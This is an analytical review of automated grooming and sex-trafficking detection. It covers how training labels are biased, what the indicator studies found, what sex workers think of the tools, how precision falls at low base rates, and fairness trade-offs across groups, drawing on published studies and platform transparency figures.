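If the model underestimates danger when explicit words are missing, those words probably contribute a good deal to its scores. Adult sexual chat is full of explicit words and might therefore score high. But the researchers tested only grooming chats, so they could not measure how often the model would flag innocent people.

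Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, found a similar weakness in three models and linked the missed cases to indirect language and to misspellings, abbreviations and other words outside the models' vocabulary. If unfamiliar dialect spellings had the same effect, they would lower a writer's score and lead to missed grooming rather than false accusations.

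### Large language models

A large language model could in principle use context that the older detectors miss, such as a mention of a job or a shared flat. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on eight snippets from Perverted Justice chats. Some were openly sexual, while others were only flirtatious or discussed something like a phone call. The researchers asked each model in four ways whether there was grooming, and repeated every question ten times.

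Researchers concluded that no model was clearly suitable for preventing grooming. Llama 2 and a small Mistral model sometimes gave opposite answers from one run to the next about whether grooming was taking place, with contradictory reasons. In one run, Mistral gave a child's knowledge of safe sex as a reason the child was not being groomed, and in another it listed the same child's fear of pregnancy as a sign of vulnerability.

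The prompt told the models that one person was an adult and the other a child, which made their task easier than a real detector's. This suited the study's scenario, in which children ask a chatbot for advice, but it meant the models didn't have to work out whether one person was a child, which is what separates grooming from consensual adult chat. The experiment therefore could not produce a false accusation against two adults.

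In the study, Llama 2 and Mistral sometimes invented details, including the child's name or age. If a model made up an age while reading a chat between consenting adults, it could make a legal conversation look like a crime. All six models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so these failures may now be rarer. Measuring that would require giving current models chats between adults without stating the participants' ages.

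### Systems in use

Platforms were using grooming detectors well before these experiments. Vogt and colleagues report that YouTube ran software on video comments and livestream chats and had people check the results. Microsoft used a similar approach for Xbox Live and Skype, and licensed its software to other companies for free. These companies have far more data than academic researchers, probably including many more ordinary conversations between partners and friends. But Vogt and colleagues knew of no published details about how well the systems performed.

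That information dates from 2019 and 2020. None of the studies compared here tested a system that a platform was running in 2025 or 2026. Academic work has been sparse too. The updated search in *Toward Integrated Solutions*, which ran to December 2025, found only five more computational studies that met the review's criteria.

Meta announced in December 2023 that it was introducing end-to-end encryption for personal messages on Messenger and Facebook, which stops its servers from reading them. A detector for these messages would have to run on users' phones, as in Chehbouni and colleagues' design, which warns the user and lets them decide whether to report.

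Reliable information about age would help consenting adults more than most changes to the classifier. A platform that scanned only chats involving a known child would not scan most adult couples' chats. Vogt and colleagues warn that platforms rarely verify the ages on users' profiles, and that predators often lie about theirs. Software on a phone also cannot tell during installation whether the phone belongs to an adult or a child. A service that doesn't know its users' ages must either scan adults' private conversations or risk leaving some children unprotected.

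## Trafficking detection in escort advertisements and its effect on sex workers

Trafficking classifiers scan escort advertisements for people being forced to sell sex, but an advertisement may read the same whether the person in it works by choice or under threat. Grooming detectors have a similar problem, because a chat may not show anyone's age. US federal law treats commercial sex as trafficking if it involves force, fraud or coercion, or if the person selling sex is under 18. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021) warn in *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* that the same person may be under a trafficker's control at one time and work independently at another.

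Police want help mainly because there are so many advertisements. *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts the number posted in the United States and Canada at tens of thousands a day. Most of these advertisements probably don't involve trafficking. *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) cites 13 earlier works for the view that trafficking victims are a very small part of the sex industry.

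### How developers label advertisements

To train a classifier, developers need examples of advertisements that do and don't involve trafficking. Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues (2017), in *Always Lurking*, point out that nobody can confirm trafficking by reading an advertisement. Someone has to investigate what is happening to the person in it. Developers rarely have enough investigated cases, so they mostly use substitutes for them.

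One substitute is expert opinion. Tong and colleagues had three annotators with experience of trafficking rate how suspicious each advertisement seemed in a random sample of about 10,000. The annotators judged 3,257 of them suspicious. When they labelled the same 1,000 advertisements, they agreed 83% of the time. Two police officers who labelled smaller sets agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the officers knowing only local advertisements.

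Precision figures on the resulting dataset, Trafficking-10k, can be misleading. Tong and colleagues' best program, which used both text and images, had a precision of 71% and a recall of 62%, compared with 77% and 71% for people. But a flag counted as correct if the annotators had also found the advertisement suspicious, so a program with perfect precision could still flag many voluntary sex workers if the annotators had suspected them.

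Other developers use phone numbers to label advertisements. Shahrokh Esfahani, Cafarella and colleagues (2019), in *Context-specific Language Modeling for Human Trafficking Detection from Online Advertisements*, built a classifier that combined BERT with other ways of representing text. According to Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, its labels came from a database of phone numbers associated with trafficking victims. This is better evidence than an annotator's impression, but a number enters such a database only after somebody has noticed a victim. The label also applies to everyone else who advertises with that number, such as other workers at the same agency.

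Developers can also turn experts' beliefs directly into labels. *Weak Supervision for Real World Graphs* (2025) describes a system that sorts groups of advertisements into trafficking, spam and independent escorts. Experts wrote 12 rules for labelling the groups, based on features such as suspicious keywords and advertisements that offered more than one person. A model trained on these labels may reproduce the experts' mistakes.

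Labels from police cases reflect which advertisements officers chose to investigate. Suppose that words suggesting youth appear in 30% of escort advertisements that involve trafficking and 30% of those that don't, so the words are useless as evidence. Suppose also that officers believe the words are a sign of trafficking, and investigate 30% of the advertisements that use them but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 trafficking advertisements, they will find 90 of the 300 with the words and 35 of the 700 without. The words then appear in 72% of the known trafficking cases. If the developer trains a classifier to tell these cases from randomly chosen advertisements, 30% of which use the words, it will learn to treat youthful language as a strong sign of trafficking.

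### The Memex system

The best-documented case of biased labels comes from Memex, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that built tools for searching hard-to-search parts of the web. Hundman and colleagues describe three years of work on trafficking, mostly with advertisements from Backpage and Craigslist. The system is out of date because Backpage closed in 2018, but later developers have faced the same problems.

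Web crawlers collected the advertisements, and other software extracted phone numbers, dates, places and images. The researchers grouped advertisements with similar text, phone numbers or images, because a group may show patterns that one advertisement doesn't, such as frequent moves between cities. Police partners supplied identifiers from past and current cases of suspected trafficking, and the researchers labelled matching advertisements as positive. They had few confirmed negatives, so they used randomly drawn groups as negatives, assuming that trafficking was rare enough for most to be innocent. A classifier then gave each group a risk score.

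Hundman and colleagues later found that the positives and negatives differed in ways unrelated to trafficking. The positives came from the regions where their police partners worked, while the random negatives came from everywhere. A classifier could therefore do well by treating the name of a partner's city as a sign of trafficking. The mix of websites also differed, with Backpage accounting for 52% of the positives and 45% of the negatives in one set of about 600,000 labelled advertisements. Copied text was another problem, since a model could memorise a phrase that appeared in many near-identical advertisements.

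The remedy was to delete words that revealed a place, or to add negative examples until each place and website was about equally common among the positive and negative examples. The researchers also planned to match the sizes of the groups and to keep copies of the same text from appearing in more than one group. They preferred simple models to deep neural networks because they could see which words a simple model relied on.

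Matching places and websites doesn't correct for the police's choice of whom to investigate in each place. If officers in one city had looked mainly at Asian massage parlours, the positives from that city would still be mainly Asian women after the correction. Hundman and colleagues don't list ethnicity among the biases, but mention it as a possible clue in the case of brothels that pose as Asian massage parlours.

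Police users told the researchers that they wanted specific clues more than a single score, so the team began adding indicators to DIG, a search system that covered more than 100 million advertisements and had users in over 200 US law enforcement agencies. The indicators included movement between cities, risky sexual services and several women in one advertisement. The agency count is for use of the search system, so it doesn't show how many agencies relied on a classifier's scores.

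### Testing the clues against known outcomes

Lugo-Graulich and Meyer's guide presents a US study that tested such clues on closed cases. The researchers examined over 250 possible indicators in 1,263 advertisements from four states, knowing whether each case had involved trafficking. The National Institute of Justice funded the study, and its summary, *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), gives different totals: 27 indicators and more than 1,600 advertisements, some for massage, from seven states. According to the summary, the researchers looked for evidence of trafficking in the case files instead of relying on the charges, because prosecutors often settle for a lesser charge.

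Only four indicators predicted trafficking once the researchers accounted for the others. The table lists these four first, then some of the clues that investigators had trusted.

| Clue in the advertisement | Link with trafficking |
|---|---|
| Obscured phone number, such as emojis between the digits | Almost 12 times as likely |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | Over 5 times as likely |
| Assurances such as "100% professional" | Over 4 times as likely |
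| Language suggesting youth | Over 4 times as likely, but perhaps because of how police search |
| Stated age under 23 | Not significant |
| Several people advertised together | Not significant |
| Rules for clients, such as "no blocked calls" | Not significant |
| Prices | Not significant |
| Emojis | Not useful |
| Available at all hours | 10% less likely |
| "New in town" and similar phrases | Over 70% less likely |

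Two of the clues that the Memex team was adding to DIG were poor signs of trafficking in this study. Advertising several people together did not predict trafficking, and ads with language about movement were less likely to involve it. Non-trafficked sex workers in the study's focus groups gave ordinary explanations for many of the clues. For example, they travel or work together for safety, and they set rules for clients because they are free to choose them.

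With so many candidate indicators, a few could look predictive by chance, and the National Institute of Justice says the findings need replication on a larger dataset. Most of the cases closed before 2019, while Backpage dominated the market or soon after it shut. Traffickers can also change their wording once they learn what police look for, and Tong and colleagues say they already do.

### Ethnicity and youth as evidence

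Stated ethnicity is the most troubling of the four predictors. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) traces its use as an indicator to a 2014 paper that proposed it without explaining it thoroughly. The later study gave it some support. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer suggest that traffickers may rely on racialised descriptions more than independent workers do, though the link between stated ethnicity and trafficking disappeared in massage advertisements.

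A real correlation can still be poor grounds for suspecting someone. Suppose 2% of advertisements that don't mention ethnicity involve trafficking, and advertisements that do mention it are five times as likely to. Then 10% of the advertisements that mention ethnicity involve trafficking, and nine out of ten people whose advertisements mention their ethnicity are not trafficked.

The indicator was also whether an advertisement mentioned any ethnicity, so "white" would count as much as "Latina". A language model processes the specific word, so if the police cases in its training data mostly involved Asian women, it could learn to treat "Asian" as the warning sign. Even a rule that treated every ethnicity alike would flag some groups more often if they were more likely to state theirs, and the guide has no figures on which groups do. Developers could delete the ethnicity words, as the Memex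 researchers suggested for places, but they would lose one of the few clues that worked. Other wording might still reveal ethnicity, as Walia and colleagues found with police reports.

The evidence on youth is weaker still. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer urge caution because officers commonly search for youthful language, so it may be overrepresented in the study's sample. Sex workers who aren't trafficked use the same language to attract clients. One woman told a researcher that in her fifties she still put "young" in her advertisements.

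Photographs that look young were even less helpful. They appeared three to four times as often in advertisements from cases that did not involve trafficking, or whose outcome was unknown, as in trafficking advertisements. Yet investigators named youthful appearance as one of their main reasons for pursuing an advertisement. Filters and stolen pictures may explain some of this, since the photograph may not show what the person advertised looks like.

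### Can an advertisement reveal trafficking at all?

Some critics think better data would not help because the task is impossible. An advertisement is written for clients and need not reveal how the worker is treated. A trafficker also has a strong reason to make a victim sound willing, so the text may contain no sign of coercion.

Simonson (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts*, accepted a version of this argument. After a trafficking expert said that it is usually impossible to tell from social media whether an adult is a victim, Simonson built a program meant only to recognise posts from the sex industry. It labelled over 12,000 Instagram posts with 98.6% accuracy in testing. Recognising sex work seems to be much easier than recognising coercion, so a program sold as a trafficking detector may be good mainly at finding sex workers.

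Developers reply that a classifier only has to narrow the search. Tong and colleagues argue that police waste their limited time if they read thousands of advertisements by hand. A program that picks out a somewhat riskier set would help even if most of the set proved innocent, as long as officers treated it as a starting point. Hundman and colleagues add that several linked advertisements can reveal more than a single advertisement can. Sex workers in the indicator study similarly thought investigators should look for groups of three or more people who move every three or four days, don't seem to know the usual circuit and have no transport of their own.

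The indicator study counts against the strongest form of the critics' argument, since four clues carried some information. But the study doesn't support relying on an advertisement alone. The trafficking survivors consulted for it said that investigators should never draw a firm conclusion from indicators without other evidence, and the National Institute of Justice agrees.

There is some evidence that these tools have found victims, but not much. Hundman and colleagues write that DIG and other Memex tools led to at least three trafficking prosecutions in one year, including one in which a San Francisco court sentenced a man to 97 years to life. They also report that more than 25 victims were rescued and that the city's district attorney publicly credited the tools. However, a search system can help police trace a known suspect, or preserve advertisements as evidence for a trial, without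 detecting anyone itself. The paper doesn't report how many of these victims the tools detected, or how many voluntary sex workers police investigated during the same searches.

### What sex workers think of the tools

For *Policing sex work online*, Brown (2024) interviewed 18 sex workers, two academics and someone from a sex workers' rights organisation about police use of such programs. Most of the interviewees were in Canada. Brown explained the clues developers were using and asked whether each would point to trafficking.

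Thirteen of the 21 thought that neither suspicious words nor similar wording across several advertisements would identify exploitation, and only two thought that both would. New workers often copy other people's advertisements, and agencies reuse their own. Migrants with little English may pay someone to write theirs, so their advertisements can look alike even when nobody is controlling the migrants. Brown also describes a program that flags any advertisement containing at least three words or emojis from a list of suspicious ones, which includes "new" and "24/7". The indicator study found that phrases such as "new in town" and constant availability were, if anything, signs of voluntary work.

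Participants were more divided about what people do with their advertisements.

| Behaviour | Called it ordinary | Called it suspicious | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an advertisement and reposting it | 12 | 5 | Returning to the top of the list without paying |
| Using several names | 11 | 7 | Working in pairs for safety |
| Posting many advertisements | 11 | 5 | Reaching different kinds of client |
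| Changing contact details | 10 | 6 | Escaping a stalker |
| Charging similar prices for every service | 13 | 3 | Being new and unsure what to charge |

Thirteen participants also thought tracking cryptocurrency would fail to find exploitation, while six saw some value in it. Several pointed out that PayPal, Visa and Mastercard restrict payments to the sex industry, which pushes lawful workers towards cryptocurrency too.

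The two participants who said they had been trafficked disagreed about the clues. One thought none of them would work. The other, whom Brown calls Niki, thought that variable prices and a large number of advertisements from one person might indicate trafficking, but would treat them only as a reason to get in touch, not to send police. Niki had helped with a pilot project that used AI to contact sex workers and offer them support. The project found one trafficking victim, and most of the people it contacted resented the intrusion.

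Seventeen participants expected police use of these programs to harm the sex industry. Twenty thought the burden would fall especially on already marginalised people, such as migrant, transgender, racialised and poor sex workers, some of whom would risk arrest or deportation. Four saw some benefit, including faster searches that might free officers for other work. Only one fully supported giving the programs to the police.

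These numbers don't represent sex workers in general. Brown found participants largely through support organisations and personal contacts, interviewed only English speakers, and began the project sceptical of the technology. People under a trafficker's control at the time would have been unlikely to take part. The interviews are good evidence that innocent people do the things developers consider suspicious, but they can't show how often this happens or how well a trained classifier would distinguish these people from trafficking victims.

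Human Rights Watch's *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* responds to a US State Department report that recommended using algorithms to detect trafficking and said that language models could pick out traffickers' keywords. Human Rights Watch argues that such models will probably absorb stereotypes that have long distorted anti-trafficking work. Its main example is a government campaign that taught hotel staff to report guests who asked for extra towels or waited at the bar for someone to meet them. Many sex workers meet clients in public first and avoid traceable payments for their own safety, so a system that looks for such signs would treat their precautions as evidence of a crime.

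The statement reports no tests of language models, so its claim about them is a prediction. The indicator study supports part of that claim, because it found that rules for screening clients, which had been a trusted warning sign, had no predictive value. Human Rights Watch also cites Bhalerao and colleagues, who found that one anti-trafficking tool was ineffective and could harm the people it was meant to help. The tool collected phone numbers from sex workers' advertisements so that organisations could send mass text messages. Their study is therefore better evidence about unwanted contact than about classifiers.

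### Language-model systems of 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems try only to identify which advertisements come from the same source, not who is trafficked. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) takes this approach, noting that no large set of verified trafficking labels exists. Police could start with a known victim or suspect and use the links to find other advertisements.

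Freeman and colleagues trained language models for this task on 19.8 million different texts from 240 million advertisements posted between 2020 and 2025. They connected advertisements that shared a text or an image, and assumed that each connected group came from one person or organisation. They then trained models to judge whether two texts belonged to the same group. Their models did better than BERT and two of its successors on most measures, probably because ordinary training text contains little of the emoji-filled, deliberately garbled writing found in these advertisements.

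Linking advertisements can also harm innocent people. If an independent worker copies a trafficker's wording, or a trafficker steals her photograph, the system may connect the two. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* warns that generic or stolen material can create false connections, and Brown's interviews suggest that copying is common. One woman reused her old agency's advertisement when she began working for herself.

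*Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) links advertisements by writing style, with the stated aim of connecting them to "human trafficking vendors". But according to Freeman and colleagues, its dataset identifies vendors by their phone numbers, which shows only that the advertisements share a number. An officer who read "trafficking vendor" in the output might reasonably think the person had been found to be a trafficker.

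Other researchers study an earlier stage, when traffickers recruit people through false job offers. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Trafficker's Pitch*, collected job advertisements from websites that serve mainly Chinese and Russian speakers in the United States. They labelled an advertisement "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort site and "safe" otherwise, then removed the numbers and trained several classifiers on the text. A majority vote among classifiers had precision and recall of at least 94% on these labels.

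The labels are much less certain than that result suggests. A massage parlour that also sells sex could advertise on both kinds of site while employing only willing workers. Zhou and colleagues checked 420 advertisements by hand and found at least one recognised warning sign in 96% of the risky ones and 5% of the safe ones. But the signs included vague job descriptions and promises of high pay, which are common in dishonest or careless recruitment. The check therefore doesn't establish trafficking either.

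The classifier marked 60% of massage jobs as risky. It also marked 45% of jobs that asked for women, compared with about 4% of jobs that stated no gender preference. Traffickers may concentrate on those jobs, but the classifier may also have learned to flag recruitment for the sex industry, whether or not it was deceptive. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could fall mainly on stigmatised trades such as massage, and say that a person should review every flag before anyone acts on it.

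Prompted language models agreed with the labels less often, Gemini 63% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about 80%. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than from model errors, because the text alone doesn't show that the phone number appears on an escort site.

*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can get better labels, at least for forced labour. Charities in Britain, Nepal and Bangladesh supplied 164 job advertisements that had led people into forced labour. The researchers compared these with 300 advertisements from employers that the charities' experts had vetted. Using text or images alone, their models ranked a deceptive advertisement as more suspicious than a legitimate one 87% to 97% of the time. Combining text and images helped only a little.

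The strongest clues included the text's readability, the number of risk-related words and any mention of visa sponsorship. An honest small employer who writes in a second language and sponsors visas might therefore also score high. Wrongly flagging an escort advertisement is worse, because the consequences fall on the worker the system is supposed to protect rather than on an employer.

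## How many innocent people are flagged, and from which groups

On a large platform, nearly all of a classifier's flags could be wrong even if it flags only 1% of innocent chats. The number of innocent people flagged depends mainly on how many people are scanned. If the error rate differs between groups, innocent people in some groups will be flagged more often than those in others.

### Precision and the base rate

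Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N scanned conversations, Np are grooming, and the classifier flags rNp of them. It also flags fN(1 − p) of the innocent ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a platform scans a million conversations, of which 100 are grooming. Its detector has a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%, as Chehbouni and colleagues reported for their federated model after raising its threshold. The detector flags 78 of the 100 grooming conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags are correct, so the precision is about 0.8%. Police who followed up every flag would look into about 128 innocent conversations for each case of grooming they found.

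In the published test, the same model had a precision of 89%. The model is equally good in both cases, but grooming was far more common in the test set. About 11% of the test segments were grooming, so there were eight innocent segments for each grooming segment. The imaginary platform has 9,999 innocent conversations for each grooming conversation. The table shows how the same detector performs as grooming becomes rarer.

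| Share of conversations that are grooming | Precision | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 (the test set) | 90%* | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 128 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 1,282 |

*The published figure is 89%. The difference comes from rounding the false positive rate to 1%.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Chehbouni and colleagues note that victims often trust the abuser and may not realise that someone is manipulating them, so reports from users would undercount grooming. For images, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) states that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. That rate covers only what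 Microsoft found, and it is for images rather than conversations. Still, it gives no reason to think that 1 in 10,000 is too low.

The false positive rate would have to be 0.0078%, 128 times lower than the 1% limit, for half the flags to be correct at that base rate with recall still at 78%. Raising the detector's threshold enough to reach that rate would probably make it miss most grooming.

A platform can instead scan fewer innocent conversations. Suppose it knows its users' ages, and all 100 grooming conversations are among the 50,000 between an adult and a child. Scanning only those 50,000 would produce 499 wrong flags instead of 9,999, and precision would rise to 14%.

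Running a second classifier on the flagged conversations could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 61 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, for a precision of 38%. But the mistakes would not be independent, because a couple wrongly flagged for grooming by one classifier will probably be flagged by another. The second classifier would therefore clear fewer innocent people than this calculation suggests, and a larger share of the people still flagged would come from groups that both classifiers tend to flag wrongly.

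### What companies have reported

The best real figure for the precision of grooming detection comes from Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. Yubo told the European Commission that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. If the moderators were right, the precision was 80% in 2023 and 87% in 2024, about a hundred times higher than in the worked example.

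Yubo's software must therefore differ a lot from the academic detector, or grooming must be far more common on the app. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 78%, a precision of 87% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 86,000. Yubo may have set its threshold very high to avoid swamping its moderators, in which case it could be missing a lot of grooming, but the company gave no figure for recall. Its figures may also include some cases involving new abuse images rather than chat, and a moderator's finding that a user broke the app's rules does not establish a crime.

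This shows that a precision below 1% is not inevitable, although the worked example's arithmetic holds for any detector with the error rates it assumes. Someone who objects to a particular system because of low precision needs to know its false positive rate to several decimal places, and companies seldom publish that.

Reports about images have been much more accurate, mainly because companies often don't need to judge what an image shows. In hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Google's reviewers did not confirm 18 of the 1,576 items that its software flagged in the EU in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, so the precision was about 99% in both years. A text classifier can't rely on this kind of matching when it judges a new conversation.

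Meta reported even lower error rates, 0.32% in 2023 and 0.12% in 2024, but it counted an error only when a user appealed and won. Some people who had done nothing wrong presumably never appealed. In 2023, users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items, and Meta reversed its decision on 11,600 of them, or nearly 5%. LinkedIn measured errors in a similar way and reported none, while Microsoft said it lacked the data to calculate a rate.

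Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission's report is an admission of failure, with significant error rates and data too thin to justify scanning private messages. His criticism of the data is well founded, because the Commission itself warns that the companies' figures are not necessarily comparable. His criticism of the error rates fits Yubo's figures better than Google's, so it applies more to detecting grooming and new images than to matching known ones.

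### How many reports prove relevant to the police

German police publish the clearest count of what happens to reports once they arrive. Most of the reports come from US companies through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house. Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and commissioner for child sexual abuse put the 2024 total at 205,728 reports, of which 106,353, or 52%, were criminally relevant under German law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, about 270 a day, were not.

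The share of irrelevant reports has been stable at about half. For 2023, a Bundestag paper (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports out of the BKA's total of 180,287, or about 50%. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) says the BKA was still receiving over 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them irrelevant.

The 52% figure does not measure a classifier's precision, because the reports come from many companies and combine hash matches, classifier flags and user complaints, some of which company staff had already reviewed. "Not relevant" also means that the content was not criminal in Germany, so a classifier may have correctly found something that American law or a company's own rules forbid. This probably explains part of the difference between Google's 99% and Germany's 52%.

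A relevant report doesn't always lead to a suspect, either. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, as saying that his officers forwarded 16,000 cases to state authorities from 205,000 reports. That is about one case for every 13 reports. The remaining reports were not all mistakes, since several may concern one person and police cannot always identify who was behind an account.

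The German totals combine reports about images with reports about grooming, so there is no separate hit rate for text. A separate rate is becoming more important because grooming reports are increasing. According to the Commission's report, the clearing house's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of images, videos and other files in its reports fell from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. If grooming reports are less reliable than hash matches, as Yubo's and Google's figures suggest, the overall hit rate may fall as grooming reports make up more of the total.

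None of these counts separates people by race, sexuality or occupation. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, told Meister that the irrelevant reports invade the intimate privacy of minors in particular. That is plausible because teenagers send one another sexual pictures, but the published figures don't include the ages of the people reported.

### What a rate of 1% can hide

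The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher. In this invented example, a platform scans a million innocent conversations, and a tenth of them come from members of a group that the classifier misreads.

| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent conversations | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
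| Wrong flags | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The group accounts for a tenth of the conversations but 55% of the wrong flags, so an innocent member is 11 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person outside the group.

Flags on the group are also less reliable. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is grooming in both groups and recall is 78% in both, about one in 700 flags on the group is correct, compared with one in 65 for everyone else. An officer who treated all flags alike would therefore suspect members of this group on far weaker grounds, even though they would be flagged most often.

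No one has measured how a grooming detector's false positive rate differs between groups. In abuse filters, Sap and colleagues found false positive rates five to six times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. If a grooming detector's false positive rate were five times as high for a tenth of users as for everyone else, that tenth would receive 36% of the wrong flags.

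A developer could find such a gap by testing innocent conversations from each group separately, but would need many from each. If a classifier flags none of n innocent texts, its true false-positive rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. If it flagged none of 300 innocent chats between gay men, the developer could conclude only that the rate for such chats is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.0078%, the level at which half the flags in the earlier example would be correct, the developer would need about 38,000 such chats with no false flags.

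### An image classifier with published results

Developers of child-safety classifiers rarely publish results by group. The main exception is a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI released to vetted organisations in November 2026. OpenAI (2026) also published its model card, a document that describes how a model was trained, what it is for and how well it works. Unlike hash matching, the classifier estimates whether a previously unseen image shows abuse, so it can make the same kinds of error as a text classifier.

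Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many that showed abuse. OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision (the share of flagged images that show abuse) by 1/0.52, or 1.9. Neither estimate gives the precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 86%.

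Two companies that tried the classifier gave more concrete figures. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags (those with especially high scores) as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These rates aren't directly comparable, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags, a ban is a different test from a reviewer's confirmation, and abuse material may be more common on one service than on the other.

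The results by race measure recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier catches. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for each of the other racial groups.

This is a failure to protect Black children, but it doesn't show that the classifier wrongly accuses more Black people. If it gives lower scores to all pictures of Black people, it will also wrongly flag fewer of their innocent family photographs. If it is worse at interpreting those pictures, it could both miss more abuse and wrongly flag more innocent photographs. Only the false positive rate for each group could show which group is wrongly flagged more often. The racial tags add uncertainty because they are estimates based on US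 categories, which Rodriguez and colleagues point out do not measure physical appearance.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar ones. Without other model cards, nobody can tell whether competing products are better or worse. The same is true of grooming detectors. If a company published such results for text, most of the arithmetic above would be unnecessary.

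### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A classifier generally cannot have the same recall, precision and false positive rate for every group if the groups have different base rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, the risk-scoring system used by American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The system's developer replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

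Her formula follows from the definitions. If the precision is v, each correct flag comes with (1 − v)/v wrong ones. There are rNp correct flags, so the number of wrong flags is rNp(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the number of innocent conversations, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

If two groups have the same precision v and the same recall r, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever p differs. The exceptions are a classifier whose flags are never wrong and one that catches nobody.

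Take two invented groups with 10,000 conversations each. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming conversations | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
| Innocent conversations | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Innocent people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A, although flagged people are equally likely to be guilty in both groups. The developer could make the false positive rate 1% in both groups while keeping recall at 80%, but precision would then be 45% in group A and 62% in group B.

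The formula limits how large a disparity a company can excuse by citing this theorem. When precision and recall are equal across two groups, their false positive rates differ by the same factor as p/(1 − p), which for a rare crime is almost the same as the ratio of their base rates. The 11-fold gap in the earlier example would be unavoidable only if grooming were about 11 times as common in the group with the higher false positive rate. There is no evidence of such a difference for sex workers, LGBTQI+ people or people who date online. If the base rates are equal, the theorem allows precision, recall and false positive rates to be equal too, and any gap comes from the classifier or its data.

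The real base rates are also unknown. A developer would have to estimate them from recorded offences, which partly reflect whom the police investigated. If police had investigated group B more closely, its base rate might appear twice as high as the other group's when the two were equal, and the disparity would then seem mathematically necessary.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The most direct way to equalise false positive rates is to give each group its own threshold. Suppose a dialect's unfamiliar spellings add 0.1 to the score of every conversation written in it, whether or not the conversation involves grooming. A threshold of 0.9 for those conversations would then have the same effect as 0.8 for the rest. Innocent speakers of the dialect would no longer be at extra risk of being flagged, and the classifier would catch the same share of groomers who use the dialect as of those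 who don't.

Separate thresholds work less well if the classifier can't distinguish the group's innocent conversations from grooming. A detector that has learned to score all sexual talk as suspicious may give two gay men arranging a date the same score as a man grooming a boy. A higher threshold would avoid flagging the two men, but it would also miss the groomer. This would harm gay and bisexual boys, who already seem to be at higher risk of grooming. Only better training data or a better model can separate the two conversations.

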